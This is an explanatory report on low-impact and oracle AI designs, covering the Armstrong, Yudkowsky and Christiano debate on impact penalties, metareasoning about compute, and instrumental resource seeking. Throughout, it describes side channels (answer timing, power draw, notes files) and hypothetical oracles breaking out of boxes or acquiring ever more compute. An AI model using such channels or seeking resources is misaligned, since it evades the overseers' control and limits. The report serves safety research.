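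compared with 1 if the record gave nothing away. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the trace costs the AI 9.7 points, while $U$ can never be worth more than one. So the design does put a price on back channels, which the plain objective leaves free.

The design also settles some of the questions about the boundary. The baseline is the failure of $X$, the output is whatever the designers include in $O$, and an effect counts if it leaves evidence in the slice. If $O$ contains only the word, then a 40-second wait that the operator writes down is evidence outside the channel, and the AI does best to answer when the gas would have answered. If the designers include the arrival time in $O$, the wait is not penalized. Armstrong considers much wider channels, including a camera feed of the AI at work or the optic nerve of somebody watching it. Each addition gives the AI another way to affect the future without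 a penalty, and the design does not make the contents of $O$ safe.

However, the formula penalises evidence, which isn't the same as harm. An AI could avoid the electricity entry by using less power or by altering the record. To let the AI act as if it had never existed, Armstrong puts it in a private room that will be thoroughly disrupted after an hour. A commenter suggested that a powerful AI might cause havoc for 49 years and spend the 50th undoing the effects. Armstrong answered that it would have to recreate people and societies with false memories, and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. That is a good answer for a catastrophe but not for smaller effects. The heat from a 40-second run disperses by itself, and a job that started 39 seconds late may leave no trace after 50 years, even if the delay mattered to somebody at the time.

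The noise in $S$ also has to be right. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an ideal reasoner with access to the whole slice might always be able to tell that the AI had run, however little it did. They suggest measuring how large a random share of the data the reasoner would need to get strong evidence that it had run, which they define as a ratio of 10. They also describe a measure that compares a huge number of ordinary quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, with and without the AI. For this measure to work, its designers have to leave out the AI's own electricity consumption, the most direct physical effect of its thinking, because it depends too directly on whether the AI is on. They can include a whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise.

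The most demanding assumption is that the AI correctly identifies $X$, $O$ and itself in its own model of the world. Something has to connect the letters in the formula to the wires, machines and people in that model. Suppose the AI takes $X$ to be the event that starts a different machine in the same building. It will then try to hide that machine's traces and incur no penalty for its own. If it takes $O$ to be the whole network cable when the designers meant one field in one packet, it can use everything else on the cable freely. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI might misidentify itself and $X$, and Armstrong agreed that the symbols must be "properly grounded, or else the whole method fails".

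The design shows that the objective can have a precise meaning if the system already knows where it begins and ends. An embedded agent lacks that knowledge, among other things.

### Copies and predictors

All of this assumes that the world responds only to what an agent does, but other people and machines may also respond to how it decides, sometimes before it has done anything. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, who can read the agent's source code or is an amazing judge of character, wants to hire somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. The agent may answer every question perfectly and still be turned down because the interviewer can tell that it would steal if given the chance.

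The standard puzzle of this kind is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you also to take an open box with a thousand dollars in it. You choose after the predictor has left. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both get $101,000. Causal decision theorists would still take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Other decision theorists would take only the closed box. Whether the million dollars counts as an effect of your choice depends on which of them is right, and measuring the boxes can't settle that.

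A decision problem is action-determined if the result depends only on what the agent has done. It is decision-determined, like Newcomb's problem, if the result may also depend on what the agent is going to choose, but on nothing else about the agent. Suppose instead that a judge pays only agents that pick a box by alphabetical order without working out the consequences. This problem belongs to neither class, because two agents could pick the same box and only one of them might be paid.

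In a decision-determined problem, "only the output counts" can still be true if the output means the system's whole pattern of answers to the questions it might face, not just the word on the screen. With the alphabetical judge, it is false under any definition of the output. Like that judge, ordinary people can respond to how a system reached its answer, because computation has side effects. The two programs that print "no" for 91 do so after 6 and 89 divisions, and a customer who pays for processor time gets a larger bill for the second. Anybody who times an answer or watches a power meter is also responding to these side effects.

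Copies create a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its control, and merely similar agents as much less so, but they don't know how this would work in detail. Suppose that a second machine runs the same code as Armstrong's AI and that a separate event starts it. It runs whether or not $X$ happens, so whatever it does appears in both the numerator and denominator of the fraction and adds nothing to the first AI's penalty. In the comments on *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong gives this as the reason an independent second AI is not an issue. He is right if the first AI takes the second one's behaviour as given. But if the first AI sees its own decision as determining what both machines do, it could choose a policy for the sake of what the copy will do, and the penalty wouldn't include the copy's actions.

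Counterfactual oracles can affect one another in a similar way. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask one about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but knows that people will read the other's. Each must therefore account for the other's prediction, and the two can agree only on a forecast that comes true once people have acted on it. The design was meant to remove this kind of influence. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* makes the broader claim that oracles able to reason about each other like this would defeat both counterfactual and low-bandwidth designs by cooperating. Rubi and Johannes's ideal oracle would ignore every consequence of its answers, including those that run through copies and predictors. They doubt that training would produce one by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

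### When a stipulated boundary is good enough

The best reply to these difficulties is that designers can set the boundary by convention. A contract can fix when ownership of goods passes from seller to buyer, even though nothing physical happens to the goods at that moment. Designers can likewise declare that the output is one bit in a particular register, that it counts when it leaves the register, and that the baseline is a failed start. Anything that reaches the world by another route is leakage, and the boundary is good enough if the leakage is small.

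This disposes of the complaint that the boundary is arbitrary. It doesn't show that the leakage is small, and somebody who makes the reply has to say small in what unit. Energy is a poor choice. At 700 watts, an answer at 40.00 seconds and one at 40.01 seconds differ by 7 joules, yet an observer with a good clock can tell them apart, and timing of this precision is what allows a one-bit answer to carry 13.5 bits. If the danger is that the system will tell somebody something or persuade them of it, the right unit is the bit. Armstrong and O'Rourke already use a threshold for answers, $K$, the length of the shortest message that could do harm. The same threshold has to cover everything else that the observer can pick up:

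$$\log_2 |L| + C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n < K$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of permitted answers, and each $C$ is the most information that one of the other routes could carry to someone able to act on it. The yes/no oracle can convey 1 bit through its answer and up to 12.5 bits through its timing, so it fails this test if $K$ is five. A system that passes could still cause other harms, because a limit in bits doesn't limit how long other people's jobs wait in the queue. Those effects need their own limits, in seconds or joules.

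The $C$ terms have to be maximum values. Tests in normal use can measure how much information usually escapes, which is enough for a system that can't choose between computations or has no reason to. A system that picked its computations for their outside effects could use capacity that went unused in the tests. The sum also has to cover every run whose effects can reach the same person, because a few bits a day add up. A single notes file that the designers overlooked can make the other terms irrelevant.

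So the hardest thing to prove is that the list is complete. Designers can measure the timing of answers because they know that answers take time, but measuring the known routes doesn't tell them the capacity of a route they haven't thought of. They need an argument that also covers unknown routes, such as one based on the machine's physical isolation. If other machines run the same code, isolating one of them is not enough, because the others may make the same decisions and may be connected to the internet.

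## Do the small physical effects of thinking cancel out?

Most of the physical effects of thinking are tiny, and they mix with many other disturbances as they spread. If they average out, designers can ignore them when working out how a system affects the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI alignment, argued about this in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). Armstrong wanted to measure how much an AI changes the world, so that designers could penalise it for doing so. Yudkowsky thought the activity of the AI's own circuits would make any such measure useless.

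### Armstrong's measure

In Armstrong's set-up, a very capable AI, the master, takes exactly one action. It writes the source code of a second AI, the disciple, which then goes out and does the work. The code travels down a wire, and a random event $X$ decides what happens to it. If $X = 1$, which is very likely, the code arrives intact. If $X = 0$, the disciple never exists. (Armstrong used the same device again in his 2013 design.)

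Let $e$ be all the evidence the master has gathered and $S$ the code it is considering sending. If the master sends $S$, its probability distribution over future worlds is $P(e,S,1)$ when $X = 1$ and $P(e,S,0)$ when $X = 0$. $P(e,S,1)(w)$ is the probability of a single world $w$ under the first distribution.

Comparing the distributions one world at a time doesn't work. Any given world either contains the active disciple or doesn't, so one of its two probabilities is always close to zero, and every possible code looks as disruptive as every other. Armstrong therefore sorts the worlds into groups, $W$, whose members are alike apart from the disciple. This is called coarse-graining. The impact of the code is

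$$\int \left| P(e,S,1)(W) - P(e,S,0)(W) \right| dW$$

which adds up, over all the groups, how much more or less likely each group is when the disciple runs. To form the groups, he suggests measuring a huge number of ordinary quantities, such as every country's GDP and the amount of pesticide used on strawberries, and putting worlds with similar readings together. The master chooses the code that does best on its goal after subtracting a penalty for impact. In his illustration the goal is to make paperclips, and paperclips beyond the first thousand count for nothing, so taking over the world would gain the AI very little.

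Armstrong knew that the measure would fail without the groups, because even small differences have distant physical effects. He wrote that the species of a plant in his garden affects the positions of atoms in the sun within eight minutes, and that whether he thinks of the plant's right name or a wrong one affects them too.

He also warned that the master must estimate the two probabilities first and subtract afterwards. Suppose that a hurricane hits Florida this year with probability 0.3 whether or not the disciple runs, but that running it changes the weather so much that the outcomes in the two worlds are independent. The difference between the probabilities is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, but the probability that a hurricane hits in one world and not in the other is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Much of the argument that followed is about which of these two numbers is the AI's impact.

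### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with this penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its own butterfly effects, the large changes that grow from tiny disturbances. The AI would try to force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought that giving an AI a huge penalty over the whole world was an obvious way to build something that exerts a lot of power.

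Christiano shared his pessimism about the proposal but not his reason for it. Suppose that the goal $U$ is always between 0 and 1, and that doing nothing carries no penalty. The AI can then be sure of scoring at least 0 by doing nothing, so it will choose an action $a$ only if

$$U(a) - \text{penalty}(a) \geq 0, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \text{penalty}(a) \leq U(a) \leq 1$$

Designers need a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1 and gives at least one useful action a penalty smaller than its reward. Christiano didn't think that was very hard.

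Yudkowsky replied that this did nothing about butterfly effects, which would spread even from a box that somebody later sterilised. He wrote that any tiny disturbance grows, including "past alternative firings for transistors". If designers exempt one null action from the penalty and penalise everything else enormously, the AI will always take the null action. It could still do harm, because many different computations can lead to that action. The AI can choose among them to optimise the radiation from its circuits or the timing of its display for any other goals it has. The yes/no oracle could run any computation during its 60 seconds before returning a blank, and the radio noise from the chip would depend on which one it ran.

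What if the null action isn't free either? Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, follows that case through. When transistors switch they move electrons, and each moved electron has some minute influence on everything that a signal travelling at the speed of light could later reach. If impact means the number of things an action affects, every action scores the same maximum, $I_{\max}$, and so does every internal decision. The AI then ranks its options by

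$$U(a) - \lambda I_{\max}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The second term is the same for every option, so the AI picks the one with the highest $U$, exactly as it would with no penalty at all. The same piece of physics can therefore produce an AI that never openly does anything or one that the penalty doesn't restrain, depending on whether the designers exempt the null action.

The second failure might not show up in testing. As Arbital points out, a weak AI may have a simple model of the world in which most actions don't affect most things, so the penalty works. Once the AI learns enough physics to recognize that everything it does affects everything else, the penalty stops influencing its choices. By then, the AI may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

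Measuring how far things move, instead of counting them, doesn't help much in a chaotic system, where small differences quickly grow into large ones. Arbital discusses a penalty equal to the expected distance between the outcome of a plan and the outcome of doing nothing. Whatever the AI does, the air molecules will all end up in different places than if it had done nothing, so the penalty is no larger if the AI steers them into a hurricane where it wants one. This penalty corresponds to the 0.42 in the Florida example, which comes from the calculation Armstrong told readers not to do.

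### Effects that nobody can predict

Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Moving its electrons differently may well change next year's weather, but the AI can't tell how, so it assigns a hurricane the same probability either way. He thought ignorance was only part of the reason. Many chaotic systems that take in a lot of randomness settle into a stable spread of outcomes, which a change to one input hardly disturbs. He argued that even for an omniscient observer, what somebody does now makes no significant difference to the odds of a coin flip tomorrow.

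Yudkowsky asked him to apply this to a concrete case. An operator asks an oracle whether a program halts. The oracle answers "YES", and seeing the word makes the operator sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

In reply, Christiano suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR of a million events. The XOR of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so flipping any single bit always flips the result. For a smaller version, let

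$$E = b \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_n$$

where $E$ is the event, $b$ is a bit that the agent controls, and the $x$'s are independent bits that it doesn't. Suppose that the agent has a best guess about each $x$ and is right 95 per cent of the time.

With one other bit, the agent can choose a value of $b$ that makes $E$ happen with probability 0.95. Flipping $b$ cuts that to 0.05, a shift of 0.9. With two other bits, its guess about their XOR is right if both guesses are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Flipping $b$ now moves the probability of $E$ from 0.905 to 0.095, a shift of 0.81, or 0.9². Every further bit multiplies the shift by another 0.9, so in general

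$$\left| P(E = 1 \mid b = 1) - P(E = 1 \mid b = 0) \right| = 0.9^n$$

For a hundred bits this is about 0.00003. The result depends heavily on how well the agent knows the other bits:

| Agent's confidence in each of the other bits | Shift with 1 other bit | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 99.99% | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

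A commenter called wedrifid objected that the sneeze in Yudkowsky's story does decide whether there is a hurricane, and that the "background probability" of one only reflects our ignorance. This is true in the XOR model, where flipping $b$ always changes $E$, so the probability of a difference is 1. But flipping $b$ changes the probability of $E$ by 0.00003, and Armstrong's penalty uses that number. Christiano was therefore right on the narrow question of whether unpredictable disturbances would swamp this particular measure.

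wedrifid also pointed out that the agent keeps some influence if it has any information at all about every one of the other bits. Christiano accepted this but didn't think that a shift of $2^{-\text{billion}}$ was worth distinguishing from zero. To keep a large influence over an event with very many inputs, the agent would need nearly perfect information about nearly all of them.

XOR is a convenient choice for Christiano because no other way of combining bits is as sensitive to each of them. He claimed that the argument still works as long as the event is sensitive enough to many different inputs, which is a reasonable assumption for the weather. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of weather prediction at about ten days and argues that greater intelligence can't overcome limits of this kind.

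Small causes are hard to use in a chaotic system because forecast errors grow along with the effects of those causes. Suppose a run of the oracle warms the air outside by a millionth of a degree, and the best forecaster knows the temperature to a tenth of a degree. The effect starts out a hundred thousand times smaller than the error. The two grow at about the same rate, so the error ruins the forecast long before the effect is large enough to matter.

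Christiano's calculation covers a single push. An agent that sees the results and can act again may be able to steer a system that it couldn't steer with one push. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, as long as they keep adjusting what they do from day to day. Similarly, a pinball player can't plan a shot several bounces ahead but can do well by reacting quickly each time the ball comes back.

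### Effects that somebody can predict

wedrifid then offered a case in which the oracle can see what is coming. Somebody again asks whether a program halts. The oracle works out that it does, and that this amounts to a proof of a theorem which, though the researchers don't know it yet, would lead to new applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. Given what it knows of psychology and economics, it can narrow the consequences down to a few very different futures. Refusing to answer would probably be worse, because it would show how much hangs on the question. The oracle's instructions are to change as little as possible, and its train of thought ends with "BOOM!"

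Yudkowsky congratulated him. He wrote that one predictable butterfly effect is enough to end the hope that the AI will always be as ignorant of its effects as it is in the XOR model. He would have chosen a case in which the oracle's answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with a partner, and the oracle does everything it can to reunite them.

Both examples are about the effects of an answer, but the effects of thinking can be just as predictable. In the pump example, a 40-second wait lowers the probability that the operator acts on a "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6. This shift of 0.3 is about 11,000 times the shift in the hundred-bit example. It doesn't cancel out, because the wait is one of only a few things her decision depends on.

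Armstrong's remedy was a stricter penalty. He would penalise a deviation in any one of the quantities that define the groups as heavily as a deviation in all of them, rather than averaging over them. He would also use the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't escape the penalty by seizing the world and restoring the readings later. If the AI foresees that it will affect even one quantity, it does nothing.

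That could easily leave the AI with nothing it is willing to do. Armstrong gives the example of a safe-AI company that will list its shares the next day and publish the results of its first test just before. The AI can predict how the results would affect the stock market, so it stays silent. He wanted to avoid this by choosing quantities that respond chaotically to small disturbances and predictably to large ones, perhaps the market's volatility instead of its level. He admitted that this would be hard. His approach also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about the null action, since a silent AI is still computing and can still choose how it does so.

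### Christiano's register

Christiano himself suggested not counting the effects of the answer. The AI sits in a well-insulated box, and a quantum measurement, $X$, determines whether its actions have any effect. The penalty compares the worlds where $X = 0$ and $X = 1$ only outside the box and only for the next hour, averaging over everything that might be inside the box. The operators give the AI a goal and one register, $R$, for its answer. After thirty minutes they destroy everything in the box except $R$. After an hour they take $R$ out and read it.

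In wedrifid's example, the AI would write its answer in $R$ and nothing predictable would happen outside for the rest of the hour. The new physics and new energy source would come later, when the penalty no longer applied, so the AI would have no reason to prevent them. It would also have no reason to reunite any couples.

The procedure also handles several effects of thinking. The operators always read the answer after an hour, so they learn nothing from how long the AI took to compute it. A notes file inside the box doesn't survive to influence the next run. Electricity use is harder to handle. If a meter outside the box records the power draw during the first half hour, the record changes the outside world within the hour, but it adds to the penalty only if the groups of worlds are fine enough to separate different meter readings. Finer groups would catch more of these effects, but they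 would also make it harder for the AI to run at all without a penalty.

Yudkowsky wondered whether the impact measure added any safety. He thought the safety came from giving the AI a goal that ends after an hour, limiting its answer to a few bits and blowing up the computer. Christiano replied that the penalty also discourages the AI from breaking out during the hour to secure its reward, but he agreed that this was "just a formalization of 'stay in the box'". He said he had continued the debate only to show that butterfly effects from shuffling electrons weren't a good objection to such a proposal.

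He had considerable doubts about the proposal. He wasn't sure that anyone could define the hour, the inside of the box or the distance between worlds in terms that an AI would apply correctly. The whole penalty depends on reading the AI's beliefs, which was another "huge" problem. The AI might send something out of the box that would wait until the hour was over before acting, though he thought this would be hard to do without some predictable effect in the meantime. The AI could also choose its answer maliciously, and he was very sceptical that anyone could prevent that.

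### What doesn't cancel

"Cancel out" loosely describes what Christiano showed. The unpredictable effects still happen, and some may be enormous. But they don't make any particular outcome noticeably more likely in the AI's judgement, so the AI can't use them to bring about an outcome it wants. We can therefore set aside the effect of one run on next year's hurricanes, and the effect of a thought about a plant on the atoms in the sun.

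Arbital objects that judging an AI by the effects it can foresee confuses the map with the territory. The worry is that the AI could release poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. This would not be allowed if the groups of worlds are sensible. Effects that all point in the same direction add up, even when their details are unpredictable. Suppose the poison gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The AI can't name a single victim, but it can predict about ten extra deaths, and a measure that counts deaths will include them. Similarly, nobody can say which molecules the chip's heat will speed up, but a 40-second run always releases 28,000 joules, and a thousand such runs release 28 million.

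The argument also doesn't apply to what other people can find out. In the XOR model, the agent can barely influence $E$, yet anyone who later learns all of the other hundred bits can work out the agent's bit from $E$ with certainty. Nobody will ever do this with a hurricane, but it is quite feasible with a power supply. If the load on a building's supply varies by many kilowatts, an extra 700 watts hardly changes anybody's forecast of the total, but a manager with a separate meter on every other machine can subtract their readings and see how much power the chip is drawing. An effect can therefore reveal something about what a system is thinking even if the system can't use it to steer the world.

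An effect's size is a poor guide to whether it survives. The chip's radio emission is very weak, but a receiver built to pick it up responds to it in much the same way each time. A scheduler starts the next job whenever the accelerator becomes free, and the operator gets impatient at 40 seconds on most days. Someone who can only watch outcomes needs roughly $1/d^2$ observations to distinguish a probability shift of size $d$ from chance. Detecting the operator's response to the wait, where $d$ is 0.3, would therefore take about a dozen answers, while detecting the effect on the event with a hundred unknown inputs would take about 1.4 billion.

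## How does a rational agent decide how much to think, and when does it ask for more compute?

When the oracle spends 40 seconds on a question, some rule inside it determines when it stops thinking. The rule may be as crude as a timer. Rational metareasoning is a theory of what the rule should be, in which an agent chooses its computations much as it chooses its actions. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald laid the foundations in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) had already proposed assigning utilities to computations as well as to actions in the world.

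In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) describes a chess player who thinks that moving her c-pawn is best but isn't sure. She can move the pawn, think more about that move, or consider what her bishop could do, but more thinking uses up time on her clock. Sezener separates external actions, such as opening a door, from internal ones, such as writing data to memory. In a mobile robot, both often use the same time and energy, so the robot has to weigh them against each other.

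### The value of one more step

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in a decision from a further step of thinking, minus that step's cost. For a computation $c$ and present beliefs $b$,

$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b']\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $b'$ stands for the beliefs the agent may hold afterwards and $U(a)$ for how well action $a$ turns out. The first term is what the agent expects to get if it thinks and then takes its best option, and the second is what it expects if it acts now. A computation that couldn't change the choice has no benefit, however interesting its result. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, and acts once none has a positive value.

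This formula looks only one step ahead, which can make an agent stop too early. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can run slow simulations that each improve her estimate of the danger to one city. One simulation may not be enough to rule out an evacuation, so it seems worthless on its own, even though two or three might be enough.

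To allow for this, researchers treat the whole course of thinking as a decision problem of its own, a metalevel decision process. It has four parts:

- the states are the agent's possible beliefs, such as the manager's estimates for each city;
- the actions are the computations it could run, plus a special action that ends the thinking;
- the transition probabilities give the chance that a computation changes one set of beliefs into another;
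- the rewards are a charge for each computation and, on stopping, the expected value of the best decision under the beliefs the agent then has.

This process gives the full value of computation, which is the improvement from running $c$ and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved.

Callaway and colleagues tested how much it matters to look more than one step ahead. Their simulated agent predicted which of two outcomes would happen, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which reduced its score. The one-step rule did markedly worse whenever the best policy would have gathered more than one piece. A rule they trained to estimate the value of computation scored 20.3 per cent higher on average than the one-step rule, and never fell more than 5.19 per cent short of the best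 possible policy.

Solving the metalevel problem exactly is impractical in most real cases, because deciding how to think also takes computation. Sezener cites a proof that, for a general class of problems, finding the best sequence of computations is harder than solving the original problem. With a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning would therefore probably do worse than none, since it would use more computation to reach the same answer. Practical systems use approximations, often learned ones. How long such a system thinks depends at least as much on its training as on the theory.

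### "No external effects"

Callaway and colleagues explicitly assume in the metalevel model that computations "have no external effects" and therefore always incur a negative reward. In this model, the world outside the agent changes only when the agent stops thinking and acts, as it does for Alexei in the turn-based game.

To see what the assumption does, take an agent with two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is worth 16 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 5.33, so on average it is worth 8. Without further thought the agent takes A and gets 10. If a computation can tell it which kind of B it has, it takes B a quarter of the time and A otherwise, and expects

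$$0.25 \times 16 + 0.75 \times 10 = 11.5$$

Finding out is worth 1.5. If the computation costs 0.5 in time, its value is 1, and the agent should run it.

Suppose the run also does 2 units of harm outside the machine, perhaps by delaying someone else's urgent job. The true value is 1.5 − 0.5 − 2 = −1, so the computation shouldn't happen. An agent whose model subtracts only the 0.5 for time still gets +1 and runs it. The agent has reasoned correctly from its model, and a better approximation to the optimal policy wouldn't help.

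Adding the outside effects to the reward for each computation is the obvious repair and would stop the run in the example, but it would also remove a safeguard that the assumption provides by accident. If every computation has a negative reward until it improves a decision, the agent never has a reason to run one just for the heat or delay it causes. Once outside effects enter the reward, some of them may count in a computation's favour, and a computation that does nothing for the decision could be worth running.

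An older model had already made room for some of these effects. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper he first presented in 1987, divides the value of running a computation in two. The object-related value, $V_o$, comes from knowing more about the problem, for example which treatment suits a patient. The inference-related value, $V_i$, covers what the computing itself costs the people who rely on it. A physician may lose by waiting for an expert system's advice, or by not understanding the reasons behind it. Horvitz combines the two as

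$$V_c = F(V_o, V_i, \phi)$$

where $V_c$ is the overall value and $\phi$ is background information about how the two parts depend on each other.

He doesn't assume that $F$ is a simple sum, and the pump example shows why. Suppose the pump is safe and the only question is whether the operator restarts it. A quick answer is right with probability 0.90, and she acts on a quick "yes" with probability 0.9. A slow answer is right with probability 0.99, but she acts on a slow "yes" with probability only 0.6. The chance that the pump restarts because of a correct answer is 0.81 for the quick answer and about 0.59 for the slow one. The extra thinking makes the answer more accurate but less useful, and a fixed penalty per second wouldn't reflect this unless somebody had set it with her in mind.

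Horvitz's model still covers only the drawbacks that somebody thinks to include. He worked with physicians in intensive care and tissue pathology to find out how they valued speed, accuracy and clear explanations. They could tell him what a delay meant for their own patients, but they had no particular reason to mention effects on the next user of the computer.

His definition of an action is broader than his list of costs. He describes a decision or action as "an irrevocable allocation of valuable resource". By that standard, using an accelerator for a minute is an action even if nothing appears on the screen, because the minute can't be recovered. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* makes the choice to keep thinking explicit for robots. In some of its settings, a robot must decide when to take an "identity action", which leaves it where it is while it deliberates further,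 taking up time it could have used to move.

### How demand grows as compute gets cheaper

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) points out that each person has one brain with a fixed capacity, while computer scientists who are short of time often use more computation. An agent that can get more compute has to decide how much is enough.

Take a yes/no question whose correct answer is worth 1, and suppose that the chance of error after $n$ units of compute is $1/n$. Two units are then no better than tossing a coin, and every doubling halves the error. If a unit costs $k$, doubling from $n$ to $2n$ is worthwhile when

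$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{2n} = \frac{1}{2n} > kn$$

With a penalty of $10^{-6}$ per unit of compute, going from 512 to 1,024 units reduces the error by 0.00098 and adds a penalty of 0.00051, so the agent does it. The next doubling would reduce the error by 0.00049 and add a penalty of 0.00102, so the agent stops at 1,024. With a penalty of $10^{-12}$ per unit, it stops at 1,048,576. With no penalty, it never stops, because every doubling removes some error.

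If a unit is one second on the 700-watt chip, the agent stops after 17 minutes in the first case and after 12 days in the second. When the penalty per unit is a million times smaller, the agent uses about a thousand times as much compute, so its total penalty falls from about 0.001 to 0.000001. By that measure the agent has become more frugal, but the heat it gives off and the time that others wait depend on how much it computes, so both rise about a thousandfold.

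These figures depend on how quickly errors fall. If each extra unit of compute halved the error, the agent would stop at 19 units at the higher price and 39 at the lower one. If halving the error took four times the compute, it would stop at about 8,000 and 67 million units respectively. At a price of zero, it would never stop in any of these cases. The oracle that thought for 60 seconds instead of 2 to gain a tenth of a percentage point acted as if the price were zero, and only its deadline stopped it.

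A deadline limits an agent's time but not how much compute it can use in that time. If an agent has 60 seconds left and isn't charged for hardware, it would gain from a second chip, then a third, as long as it could divide up the work.

### From wanting certainty to wanting resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is closely associated with the argument that even a modest question could lead a machine to seek enormous resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. For a machine that answers questions, more computing is one such aim, because the machine is never completely sure that its answer is right and more computing would make it a little surer. If more computing has no downside for the machine, it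 always has a reason to get more. *Instrumental convergence*, an online encyclopedia article, gives an extreme example in which a computer whose only goal is to solve a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis tries to turn the whole Earth into one giant computer.

The article limits the thesis to agents whose goals are unlimited. The stopping calculation suggests that this restriction offers little reassurance. A correct answer there is never worth more than 1, yet the agent's demand for compute stays finite only because of the penalty for using it. Capping an agent's reward without penalizing its computation therefore doesn't limit how much it computes.

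*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, argues that his scenario needs an agent that can rapidly get better at predicting its environment by modifying itself, and that there are important limits on this. Such limits would affect how powerful the agent could become more than how much compute it would use. Suppose missing data adds 0.05 to the error and no amount of thought can remove it, so the error is $0.05 + 1/n$. Each doubling of compute still reduces the error by $1/(2n)$, so the agent stops at the same 1,024 units but gets a worse answer.

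A more basic question is whether a machine that answers questions has goals. In *Dreams of friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it must, because "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to choose what information to gather and which of a vast number of possible answers to give, and he thought only a powerful optimisation process could do this.

A commenter, Shane, proposed as a counterexample a program that takes in data, updates a huge probability distribution and halts. He compared it to GZIP, the file-compression program, and saw no reason why it would try to acquire more resources. Another commenter, Vladimir, replied that assembling accurate beliefs is a goal like any other and leads to the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. Yudkowsky replied that if the program searches through arbitrary algorithms for one that predicts well, the best predictor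 it finds might contain a self-improving AI. Shane conceded that this could be a problem for a program that runs arbitrary code, but not for the simpler kind he had in mind. Yudkowsky then asked whether the simpler kind could infer Newton's laws, and said that if it couldn't, it fell well short of an oracle.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) reconstructs Yudkowsky's essay as an argument about systems that learn to imitate people. In this reconstruction, imitating someone means predicting what they would do. Predicting very well sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and those decisions must serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easiest to achieve after gaining complete control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the system that directs its attention will recognise this and try to take control.

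They reject the last two steps. Making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and taking over the world is a poor way to achieve it. Their main objection, though, is about what the attention-directing part would believe about its own choices. They describe two models it might have. In Model N, its choices affect only the computation in progress. In Model M, its choices change the state of a computer on Earth, which can affect other things on the planet. Both models fit everything the part has experienced, but Model N is much simpler, so a good learner will adopt it and see no way to influence anything outside the computation with its thoughts.

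Cohen and Hutter argue that a system can't compare possible choices just by understanding the Earth, including the computer it runs on, even if it must already understand these to imitate people well. It also has to work out what would follow from the choices it won't make, and an accurate description of the Earth contains only the one it does make. Model M therefore needs extra rules for inserting each imagined choice into the right machine, and these rules make it more complex.

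They also consider side channels, the physical routes by which a computation could affect the outside world before it produces an output. Engineers build computers to keep to their specifications, so before the system first exploited a side channel, it would have seen no such effect and would have had no reason to look for one.

This is a good reply to the version of the argument they state. But it treats side effects as rare hardware failures, and most of the effects in this report happen every time a machine runs, even when it works perfectly. Heat leaves the chip, the clock advances and the next job waits. These effects don't refute Cohen and Hutter, because their argument depends on what the system can observe, and a pure predictor doesn't observe the queue. However, a system that can read a clock or open a notes file written by its earlier runs has evidence that its computing affects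 something outside the present computation, and Model N has to become more complicated to account for those effects.

In the 2008 comments, Vladimir guessed that a system starts computing outside its box when it can see its own hardware and its surroundings as parts of the same computational process. Shane found this plausible and thought the line between computing inside the box and outside it might be very thin.

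Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They think agents that plan over the long term pose a real danger, and suggest that regulators restrict them. Many current language models fall between imitators and long-term planners. Developers first train them to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to train them to reach correct answers, and often give them tools.

### Asking for a second chip

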